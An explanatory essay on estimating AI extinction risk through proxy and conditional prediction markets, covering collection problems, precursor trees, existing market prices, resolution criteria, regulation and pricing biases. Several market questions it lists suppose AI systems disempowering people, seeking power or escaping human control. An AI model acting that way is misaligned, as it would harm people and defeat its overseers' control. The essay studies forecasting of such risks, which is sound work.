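# Estimating AI catastrophe risk from conditional and proxy-question prediction markets

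## Why price other events instead of extinction itself?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election. Many people read the prices as probabilities. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like a similar probability for E, the event that AI causes human extinction before a stated date. No market can provide this directly, because a trader who correctly bet that E would happen would not be alive to collect the winnings. Forecasters instead use events whose outcomes people will be alive to check, and try to infer from them a credence in E, meaning a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Most of the difficulty lies in this inference.

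### Event contracts

People on these exchanges trade event contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens before the expiry date and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract pays the reverse. (The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States.) People commonly read a Yes price of $0.60 as a 60% chance of the event.

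The case for reading prices as probabilities rests on traders' incentives. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects a Yes contract to return 70 cents, so at 60 cents she expects to make 10 cents on each one. She keeps buying, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 50% has the same reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and anyone with better information can profit by trading on it, which moves the price. Prices have a decent record as forecasts. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) cites studies going back to 1979 in which they predicted outcomes at least as well as rival methods such as expert polls. Manipulation, fees or the cost of tying up money for years can still make a price differ from a probability.

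Trading on CFTC-registered exchanges passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Very little of that trading may concern AI, since sports reportedly account for more than 85% of the volume at Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges. Manifold and Metaculus matter more for this subject, and neither uses dollars. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes Manifold, where any user can open a yes-or-no market and others trade in it with mana, a play currency. Metaculus users don't trade. They submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, so the site's numbers are forecasts rather than prices.

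Whatever currency a market uses, someone has to rule on whether the event happened and pay out accordingly. This process, called settlement, depends on the contract's exact wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post on prediction markets, describes a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "out of power", which counted anything that prevented him from fulfilling his duties. That wording leaves it unclear whether half an hour in a stuck elevator would count. A contract on "an AI catastrophe" would raise many more questions of this kind.

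### Nobody can collect

Suppose an exchange listed a contract that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct and nothing otherwise. The contract would be worthless to a trader who cares about money for the usual reasons, however likely she thinks extinction is, because she would be dead when it paid out.

Traders have reason to buy No even if they think extinction is fairly likely. Suppose a No contract costs 97 cents and a trader's money would otherwise sit idle until the settlement date. If humanity survives, buying No leaves her with a dollar instead of 97 cents, and if it does not, neither sum is any use to her. As the economist Robin Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, "no one is left afterward to collect on bets". She therefore buys No even if she puts the chance of E at 20%, which would ordinarily make the contract worth only 80 cents. Other traders reason the same way,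 and the price of Yes falls towards zero. We would therefore see a price near zero whether traders thought extinction impossible or fairly likely.

Rewarding forecasters with points instead of money does not solve the problem. In October 2025, the Metaculus question on human extinction by 2100, which jzima (2017) opened, stood at 1%. A commenter had recommended entering the lowest probability allowed, since that earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it does not. The commenter called the remark "pseudo humorous", but *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes it, suggests that some forecasters take such advice seriously. It is therefore hard to know how much of the 1% reflects forecasters' beliefs and how much reflects tactics. On a Manifold market about extinction before 2030, one commenter noted that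 Yes holders could still get paid if everyone uploaded their minds to computers, because the criteria count only biological humans.

One way people have tried to get around this problem is to pay the believer first. The sceptic hands over money today, and the believer repays a larger sum later if the world still exists. The economist Bryan Caplan has such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, which comes due in 2030. These bets do reward the believer, but the terms are a weaker guide to her credence than they appear, because her break-even point also depends on interest rates. Suppose she receives $100 now and owes $200 in thirteen years. If money earns no interest, she breaks even at a credence of 50%. If money earns 5% a year, the $200 is worth only about $106 today, and she breaks even at just under 6%.

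Repayment is also uncertain. Ted Sanders, a reader commenting at Econlib (2017), described the Caplan bet as a bet that both parties or their estates will remember to settle, that real interest rates will stay low, and that the world will not end. He thought the first mattered most. The sceptic may also struggle to collect, since someone who expects the world to end before 2030 has little reason to set aside money for repayment.

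Hanson suggested trading places in a shelter, which would stay valuable until very near the end. He imagined a refuge in a mine with years of food and about eighty residents, thirty of them amateurs holding tickets. Each refuge would have a matching holiday resort, which would also issue tickets. Some tickets would be valid only if a named event had just occurred, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia. The price of such a resort ticket would rise with the chance of the break. The price of the matching refuge ticket would rise with both that chance and the chance that a disaster follows in which the refuge saves lives, so comparing the two prices would give some idea of the danger of such a disaster.

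The refuge-ticket scheme is ingenious, but it fits AI badly. A ticket is worth extra only in disasters that the refuge would survive, so if a hostile AI could reach the mine, the ticket would carry no premium however likely that outcome was. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, a post about Hanson's wider plan to choose policies by market prices, treats collecting winnings as less of a problem because many such disasters would be slow or leave survivors. Its main objection is that people are irrational about these risks and markets can do little to correct them. That seems right to me for any market design, because a trader who bets against catastrophe wins every year until one happens.

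### Three kinds of substitute

Traders can collect on a bet about a precursor, such as an AI incident or a capability milestone, which bears on the chance of extinction and can be settled while people are still alive. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, included a precursor question, to be answered by 2030, about the findings of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

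Traders can also collect on a disaster short of extinction, because people would survive to settle the question. In October 2025, for example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. But real-money versions of such questions may face legal trouble in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC's proposed rule of June 2026 treats contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war as "highly likely" to be against the public interest. Some of the AI disasters that people fear would fall into those categories.

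The remaining substitute is an outcome conditional on an AI policy, such as whether an AI accident will kill more than 100 people by 2032 if the United States requires a licence to train the largest models by 2028. Such a question requires a conditional market, in which the exchange cancels all trades and refunds the money unless the condition comes true.

dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, explains the refund with a treaty to cut carbon emissions. One person stakes $9 that emissions will go up, and another stakes $1 that they will go down. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes the other's stake. If it does not, both get their money back. Should the odds settle at 9 to 1, that suggests a 90% chance of rising emissions in the worlds where the treaty passes.

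The refund is what makes the price conditional. Write B for the policy, O for the outcome and r for the price of a contract that pays $1 if O happens. The buyer gains or loses only if B comes true, so her expected profit is

P(B) × [P(O|B) − r],

which is zero when r = P(O|B). The chance of the policy itself drops out of the break-even price. It does affect how much anyone stands to win, and a market on an unlikely policy therefore gives traders little reason to bother. Metaculus does something similar without money in what it calls conditional pairs. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs*, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. The site scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

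Even a perfect conditional market on extinction would give P(E|B), the probability of extinction (E) given that an event B happened, not P(E|do(B)), the probability of extinction if someone intervened to make B happen. For example, an alarming year in AI could make both a strict law and extinction more likely, so the two would be correlated even if the law did nothing to cause extinction.

### From a precursor to extinction

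Let A be a precursor. Either A happens or it does not, so the probability of extinction splits into two parts:

P(E) = P(A)P(E|A) + P(not A)P(E|not A).

This identity holds for any event A, and it links the price of a precursor to a credence in extinction. A market on A gives P(A), and therefore P(not A) = 1 − P(A), but it doesn't give P(E|A) or P(E|not A).

In forecasting research, the idea of approaching existential risk through short-run precursors comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, and his colleagues. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most may take decades to settle, while it is debatable how much the questions that settle soon bear on them. They propose a conditional tree, which breaks the distant outcome into a sequence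 of nearer events and assigns a probability to each branch.

Their example, with invented numbers, begins with whether an AI system will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. They give that 50%. A high score raises the chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 from 10% to 45%, and both events raise the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 (a broader category than extinction, but it can stand in for E here). With a high score, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if growth is very fast and 8% if it is not. With a low score, the figures are 5% and 1%. Averaging over growth gives

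P(E|A) = 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.08 = 13.4%

P(E|not A) = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 1.4%

and the identity then gives P(E) = 7.4%. If a market on the APPS score rose from 50% to 80%, someone who kept these conditional probabilities would move to 11%.

A sceptic might accept the same market price but think the chance of extinction is 2% after a high score and 1% after a low one. Her estimate starts at 1.5% and rises to 1.8%. The two of them agree about the precursor, but their final estimates of extinction differ by a factor of six. The price can't settle their disagreement, because without restrictions on the conditional probabilities, a price of 50% is compatible with any value of P(E) from 0 to 1.

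A precursor is useless if it doesn't change the probability of the later event. In a second tree, Karger and colleagues replace the APPS score with a Red Sox victory in the World Series. The later probabilities are the same whether the team wins or loses, so P(E|A) equals P(E|not A) and the market price has no effect on the estimate. They propose ranking candidate questions by an "Evidence Ratio", the gap between forecasters' average answers on the two branches divided by the typical spread of answers within a branch. A good precursor must also have a reasonable chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fears of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely change anyone's mind.

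A second market could supply the missing terms for events that traders can outlive. dynomight discusses a market, run in points, that gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Separate markets gave the chances of a launch and of a declaration, and applying the identity to all three numbers gave a 5.4% chance of a launch without a no-fly zone. This method fails for extinction because a contract on E given A pays out only if E happens, which brings back the collection problem. Metaculus does have a question on whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, with a forecast of 22% in October 2025, but a forecaster who correctly answered "yes" would not survive to receive the points.

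The missing terms have to come from judgement. Karger and colleagues propose improving that judgement through reciprocal scoring. They split skilled forecasters into separate teams, ask each team to predict the other's median answer, and score the predictions straight away. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about P(E|A) without waiting until 2070. But the method rewards teams for matching what other careful forecasters believe, and Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They also say that no one yet knows how quickly the link between near-term indicators and long-run outcomes weakens.

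## Which markets of this kind exist, and what do they say now?

In late 2026, the questions most directly about extinction are on Manifold and Metaculus, which don't use real money, and most of these questions have drawn fewer than a hundred people. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money exchanges, attract far more trading, but their AI questions, such as whether a company will pause training or Congress will pass a law, mostly settle within about a year.

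### Incidents and capability milestones

In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that a malfunctioning AI system would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032. They gave a 25% chance that one would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion of damage in that time.

Metaculus asked *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and in January 2025 sixteen forecasters put the probability at 7.9%. Several events would count under Manifold's question of the same name, including AI systems denying at least 1% of a country's population access to all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year or more.

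Questions about capability milestones attract more forecasters. By July 2026 about 1,900 people on Metaculus had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, and the community's date was October 2032. Real-money markets on these milestones are smaller. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page that tracks a Polymarket contract, showed 504 traders and $78,000 of total volume in June 2026. Only about $9,000 was available for the next trader to trade against. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI, so its price reflects the chance of an announcement. OpenAI could announce AGI for marketing reasons, or build it without announcing it.

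Some Metaculus questions link AGI directly to extinction. In early 2025, forecasters put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 50% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, falling to 8% if it arrived between 2060 and 2100. But the forecast on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was 7% in early 2025, and 2% from 142 forecasters that October. An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction and might take longer than five years, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Different people probably answered the two questions.

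### Disasters by size

The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck opened a series of markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least a given number of people before 2029, to see how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says these markets have "much less anthropic bias than extinction-based ones", because traders will usually survive to collect their winnings.

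The series has had too few traders to show this. In early 2025 the market on 100,000 deaths had 28 traders and the others had fewer than 15. The price was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000. Those prices can't both be right, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. On a busy exchange, someone would profit by buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one.

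Markets on larger disasters have no more traders. By April 2025, nine people had traded on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, which was priced at 18%. Seven had traded on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, priced at 5%. One commenter there, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that in most worlds where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. If so, people who bet on yes would be paid only if AI killed half a billion people and left Manifold running, so they would have much the same trouble collecting their winnings as people who bet on extinction.

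The main forecast on extinction itself is lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), which stood at 2% with 76 forecasters in October 2025. Manifold's numbers tend to be higher. Yudkowsky opened a Manifold market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 and tried to get around the collection problem by closing it in 2027 without ruling on the answer. Traders keep any profit they have made by then from buying low and selling high. In early 2025 this market stood at 13%, while a similar one that pays out in the ordinary way stood at 5%. The difference could come from the usual incentive to bet No, or from Yudkowsky's market attracting traders who share his views. A weakness of his design is that traders profit by guessing what other traders will believe later, and no outcome ever proves them wrong.

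### Policies, and outcomes conditional on them

Several markets give the probability of an AI policy, such as a pause. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported a 40% probability that Anthropic would pause training that month. Kalshi has a broader contract on whether any of four leading AI companies will pause research for safety reasons before 2027. Its trading volume was only $27,258 as of about February 2026, according to Kalshi's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. The closest market to one on a treaty is a Manifold question on whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect at the start of 2028, which stood at 5% in February 2025.

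In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed a 28% chance on $98,173 of total volume. By 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, the price had fallen to 9% and the volume had reached about $99,000. The price therefore fell 19 percentage points on roughly $1,000 of trading. The lower price may well be the better forecast, but a handful of people could have set it.

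All of these are estimates of P(B), the chance that the policy happens. To learn anything about its consequences we need a conditional market, and the closest examples come from Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions drawn from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. It combines lbiii's question with four earlier events to make four conditional pairs. Few people have answered the pairs on Metaculus. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* covers the same ground, and in May 2026 its prices for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 were:

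| Condition | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Someone shuts down an AI system for power-seeking behaviour before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| The response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

Only two people had traded, for a total of 230 mana, and the prices were hard to reconcile. If a condition must either happen or not, the overall chance of extinction must lie between the chance if it happens and the chance if it doesn't. The revenue prices therefore imply an overall chance of at most 13%, and the shutdown prices imply at least 13%. Both can hold only if the chance is 13%, which would require the traders to be nearly certain that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down an AI system for seeking power.

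The last row comes closest to a policy question, but it applies only if a catastrophe has already happened. Also, "insufficient" describes a response, while a legislature needs to know about a particular law. No platform seems to offer a market on extinction conditional on a pause, a statute or a treaty.

The table below lists the most informative readings, with exact wording in quotation marks. Many are from early 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026, and may have changed a lot since.

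| Question | Where | Price or forecast | Date read | Participation | Ends | Real money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?" | Metaculus | 7.9% | Jan 2025 | 16 forecasters | 2030 | No |
| "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?" | Metaculus, will_aldred | 2% | Oct 2025 | 142 forecasters | Jan 2036 | No |
| AI disaster kills at least 10,000 people before 2029 | Manifold | 56% | Early 2025 | Under 15 traders | 2029 | No |
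| "Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?" | Manifold | 18% | Apr 2025 | 9 traders | 2040 | No |
| AI kills over 5% of humanity within three months, before 2030 | Manifold | 5% | Mar 2025 | 7 traders | 2030 | No |
| "Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?" | Metaculus, lbiii | 2% | Oct 2025 | 76 forecasters | Jan 2100 | No |
| The same question under eight conditions | Manifold | 4% to 66% | May 2026 | 2 traders | 2100 | No |
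| The policy response is insufficient, if AI kills over a million people before 2050 | Metaculus | 80% | Oct 2025 | 34 forecasters | 2050 | No |
| An international pause on large training runs is in force at the start of 2028 | Manifold | 5% | Feb 2025 | – | Jan 2028 | No |
| "Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month" | Polymarket, via 24/7 Wall St. | 40% | 10 Oct 2026 | – | 31 Oct 2026 | Yes |
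| "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" | Polymarket, via ClearMarket | 9% | 3 June 2026 | $99,000 | 31 Dec 2026 | Yes |

### What counts as an AI disaster?

Markets with similar titles can cover quite different events. In the Manifold market on ten million deaths, a disaster counts only if the AI was the main cause and did something most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. The deaths must also come from a single source, though they can build up over months. Scrooge McDuck's markets exclude harm by an AI that follows an authorised human's orders.

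Suppose a general orders an AI system to poison an enemy's water supply, and it plans and carries out the attack, killing ten million people. Scrooge McDuck's wording would exclude this because the AI obeyed someone with the authority to command it. But the attack could well count on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, where 100 deaths are enough even without $1b in losses. That market's creator looks at who did the planning. A disaster counts if a human merely told the AI to cause it, but not if the AI was only a research assistant. The creator plans to cancel the bets for cases in between.

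These choices can affect the price more than the size of the disaster does. In early 2025 another Manifold market gave a 32% chance that AI would cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030. That was higher than the price for 100,000 deaths in Scrooge McDuck's series, even though the death threshold was ten times larger. The million-death market had an extra year to run, but the main reasons were probably that it included deliberate misuse by humans and that economic damage alone was enough. The narrower series is more relevant to someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control, but it doesn't cover threats such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons, which the broader question includes.

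Some cases remain unclear however careful the wording. A trader asked Scrooge McDuck about a pandemic that kills more than ten million people after a Chinese virology laboratory uses AI to design a bioweapon. Scrooge McDuck hadn't decided, but was less inclined to count it the easier it was to blame a human mistake. Under Manifold's billion-dollar question, a commenter suggested that an AI-written bug might already have caused the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a human had reviewed and submitted the code. Traders in such markets have to predict the creator's judgement as well as the event.

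Other definitions have odd consequences. On Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, eight traders gave a 15% chance of a million deaths before 2040. The rules exclude harm that the operators could reasonably have predicted, and cases where they knew of the risks and ignored them. AI companies have warned about loss of control for years, so a catastrophe of that kind might not count. On another Manifold market, about whether people will blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by 2035, one user asked whether it would count if a large fleet of self-driving cars, though safer than human drivers, killed 1,000 people over time. Another user replied that it would, so the market could resolve Yes even if AI saved many lives on the roads.

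Policy markets have the same problem. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the rules for its contract on research pauses, counts a pause in training "any model" or in "any other AI research" if the reason is safety. The rules set no minimum length, so a company could trigger the payout by halting work on one small model for a week. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* had stricter criteria. Another Manifold question requires the company to name safety as its main reason but accepts a delayed product release. Kalshi's contract could trade at 95% even if there were almost no chance of the long, industry-wide pause that some campaigners want.

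A market on an "AI safety bill" may also pay out on a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk. According to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, the previous year's version of the Polymarket contract would have paid out on a federal law that stopped AI systems from interacting with customers.

### Where the money goes

Prediction markets attract large sums on other topics. Fortune put bets on Kalshi and Polymarket around the 2026 World Cup final at $5.7 billion. Traders staked more than $1.48 billion on November's midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026). Sport dominates Kalshi's volume and made up 37% of Polymarket's in January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026). The same episode mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week,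 about seven times the total volume of the AI safety bill contract.

Even traders interested in AI seem to prefer betting on its finances. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported $6 million of trading on when Anthropic would list its shares and about $3 million on what the company would be worth at the end of its first trading day.

One reason is that these questions settle soon. Someone who buys a contract on the year 2100 has to leave the money there for over seventy years. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 would be worth less than three cents today. Play money reduces this problem but does not remove it, since Manifold users can also grow their balances faster on questions that settle next month. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, which may be why its long-range questions have attracted more participants.

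Another reason is that exchanges prefer events they can settle without argument. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, calls this quality "settlement legibility" and measures it on a scale from 0 to 4 for Polymarket and Kalshi contracts about Africa and Latin America. Sport averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98, while security and conflict averaged 0.67. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the platforms listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, with about $54.4 million in trades, and four directly about Sudan's civil war, with about $41,000.

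Adegbenro also tested whether legibility predicts which of 131 major civic events get a contract. The effect went in the expected direction but missed the threshold set in advance (p = 0.056), so the evidence is suggestive at best. Attention can also outweigh poor legibility. Contracts about American military action in Venezuela were hard to settle, yet they attracted more money than any other group of civic contracts in the data. Contracts about AI disasters seem similarly hard to settle, because someone has to decide what caused the deaths and whether the AI was to blame. That may be why the detailed death-toll markets are on Manifold, where any user can open a market and settle it personally.

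### Legal limits on disaster contracts

American law may soon rule out many of the remaining possibilities. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC decide whether to block contracts on war, terrorism or assassination. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would replace that discretion with a ban. The bill covers contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, an individual's death, war or American military operations (Grigera Naón, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*, 2026). It was the first bill aimed at the industry to pass either chamber. It then went to the House of Representatives (The Block, *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts*, 2026).

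It is uncertain how many AI questions the ban would cover. It would cover a contract on an AI system starting a war. Whether it would cover a contract on 10,000 deaths from an AI accident depends on whether "an individual's death" includes deaths in large numbers. If it does, American exchanges could not list any of the death-toll questions in the table. They might still list a question about $1 billion of damage, unless the damage came from a crime such as a cyberattack. The CFTC also bars trading related to activity that is illegal under federal or state law, according to CBS News' *Polymarket removes bets on outcome of Cornell sexual assault case*.

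Traders want to bet on grim events when they can. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket's War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* (2026) reported more than $18 million of trading on American strikes on Iran, at a time when most other platforms avoided direct bets on war. But public anger can end a market before any regulator acts. In 2026, Polymarket removed a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon after criticism on social media. Kalshi dropped its planned contracts on a much milder subject, flight cancellations, after a similar reaction, according to Roberts (2026) in *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts*.

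Contracts on AI capabilities, company decisions and legislation face none of these objections, so real-money trading will probably stay concentrated there. The connection between these events and extinction is also the hardest to judge.

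## What does a precursor's price say about the precursor's probability?

The identity that links a precursor A to extinction needs P(A), and the obvious estimate of P(A) is the price of a contract on A. This works fairly well for next week's football matches but is harder for AI precursors. Many contracts on AI precursors have low prices and settle years from now, their traders disagree widely, and some of the precursors would change how much money is worth. Each of these factors can push the price away from the probability, though not all in the same direction.

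### When traders disagree

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) derives the market price when traders hold different beliefs. It assumes that traders care only about expected profit, that each has a fixed budget, and that none can move the price alone. Each trader then bets her whole budget on Yes if she thinks A is more likely than the price implies, and on No otherwise.

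Write p for the price of Yes. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, and the pair costs $1, of which the Yes buyer supplies p. Supply and demand therefore balance only when Yes buyers hold a fraction p of all the money:

p = share of the money held by traders whose belief is above p.

At a price of 10 cents, a tenth of the money belongs to people who think A is more than 10% likely. The price reveals nothing else about their beliefs. That tenth might be certain that A will happen while everyone else puts it just under 10%, which gives an average belief of about 19%. Or they might put it just over 10% while everyone else is certain that A won't happen, which gives an average of about 1%. In general, the average belief lies between

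p² and 2p − p².

At a price of 50 cents, the average belief could be anything from 25% to 75%. This range narrows in percentage points as the price approaches 0 or 1, and Manski concludes that prices near those ends are very informative. But anyone estimating the probability of extinction will multiply P(A) by another probability, so proportional errors matter more, and these are large at low prices. At 1 cent, the average belief could be anything from 0.01% to 1.99%, a factor of about 200.

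Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had described a worst case. Real traders dislike risk, so they bet a little when the price is slightly wrong and a lot when it is very wrong. Take a trader with log utility, meaning that each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount to her satisfaction. If her wealth is y and her belief is q, she buys

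y(q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

A trader's demand is the number of Yes contracts she buys, and a negative number means she takes the No side. Her demand rises linearly with her belief about the event's probability. Across all traders, purchases and sales balance exactly when the price p equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if rich and poor traders disagree.

Under other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, but often not by much. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, and the price was usually within one point of the average belief. They also compared market prices for American football games with estimates from Probability Football, a contest in which about 1,320 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning. The prices were close to the players' average estimate.

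Their reassurance doesn't extend easily to AI disasters. They warn that the gap grows when prices are near $0 or $1 and when beliefs are widely spread, and both conditions seem to hold here. Suppose sceptics with 80% of the money put A at 1%, and worried traders with the other 20% put it at 50%. The average belief is 10.8%. Economists measure aversion to risk with a number γ, which is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for log utility. Solving for the price at three values of γ gives:

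| Traders' aversion to risk | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 20 cents |
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 10.8 cents |
| Higher (γ = 3) | 4.5 cents |

The beliefs are the same in all three rows, but the highest price is more than four times the lowest, only because of how boldly people bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that γ = 5 best fitted the football data, while data on stock market expectations suggested 1 or 2, so we can't simply pick the middle row.

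### The cost of locked-up money

Suppose careful traders put A at 1%, the contract has five years to run, and they could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A No contract will return 99 cents on average, but in five years' time. Today they will pay at most

0.99 / 1.04⁵ ≈ $0.81.

If enthusiasts have pushed Yes up to nearly 19 cents, the careful traders know the price is far too high and still have no reason to bet against it. They won't buy Yes either unless it falls below 0.01 / 1.04⁵, or 0.8 cents. For a probability q, an interest rate r and T years to run, they stay out of the market whenever

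q / (1 + r)ᵀ < p < 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

Where the price sits inside this band depends on which other traders participate. Reversing the calculation shows that a price of 19 cents on a five-year contract is compatible with careful traders putting the probability anywhere from about 1% to 23%. The band is narrower for shorter contracts, but even with one year left, the Yes price can stay near 5 cents when the probability is 1%.

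An exchange can shrink the band by paying interest on open positions. In November 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and positions. If a trader could earn 4% elsewhere, waiting costs her only half a percentage point a year, and the five-year ceiling falls from 19 cents to about 3.4 cents. The offer covers only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. Kalshi can also change the rate at any time, so no long-dated contract has a guaranteed return over its whole life.

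Polymarket was more selective. In March 2026 it paid 4% on positions in thirteen events, such as the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None of them concerned AI, so a trader who wanted to correct the price of a long-dated AI market there would have borne the full cost of tying up money until it resolved.

Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* gives an example from American football. The author runs a company that makes tools for traders, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the arithmetic is easy to check. In mid-2026, Polymarket put the Seattle Seahawks' chance of winning the next Super Bowl at 10.5%, and Kalshi put it at 8.5%. Someone who trusted the Kalshi figure could buy No on Polymarket for 89.5 cents and expect to gain 2 cents after nine months. Over the same period, the money would have earned nearly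 3 cents in government debt paying 4.4%. The market was also thin, and $30,000 would have bought every No contract on offer. In the market on J. D. Vance winning in 2028, where positions did earn interest, it took about $600,000 to move the price by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Overpriced long shots

Bettors have long tended to lose more on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. If the bias holds for AI precursors, a contract priced at 5 cents overstates the precursor's probability. In the largest test so far, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026, and calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it until the result.

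The answer depends on the averaging method. Polymarket groups related contracts under one heading, with one contract per candidate in an election, for example, and some headings contain dozens of contracts.

| What gets equal weight | Return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.8% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.3% |
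| Each group of related contracts | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.4% |

Long shots did worse in large groups than in small ones, which is why the loss disappears when all groups are weighted equally. Traders also spent the most on long shots in the groups that lost most, so the loss is largest when results are weighted by dollars spent. A series of contracts on AI death tolls would be a group of several related contracts, so the losses may be more relevant to it than the gain in the last row.

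The corrected probability is the price times 1 + R, where R is the return. A 5-cent contract then implies a probability of about 4% using the return per dollar, and 5.2% using the return per group. Political contracts alone lost 46% per dollar, which would lower the estimate to 2.7%. The technology category is probably the closest match for AI capability milestones. Long shots in that category lost 21% per contract and 19% per dollar, although the interval for the per-dollar figure includes zero.

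These corrections are large relative to the price but tiny in percentage points. Buyers of long shots paid 1.17 cents on average, and their contracts paid out about 0.94% of the time. The biggest errors in percentage points were in the middle of the range. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out nearly 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and contracts bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out about 7 points more often. Mispricing is therefore also a concern for precursors with mid-range prices.

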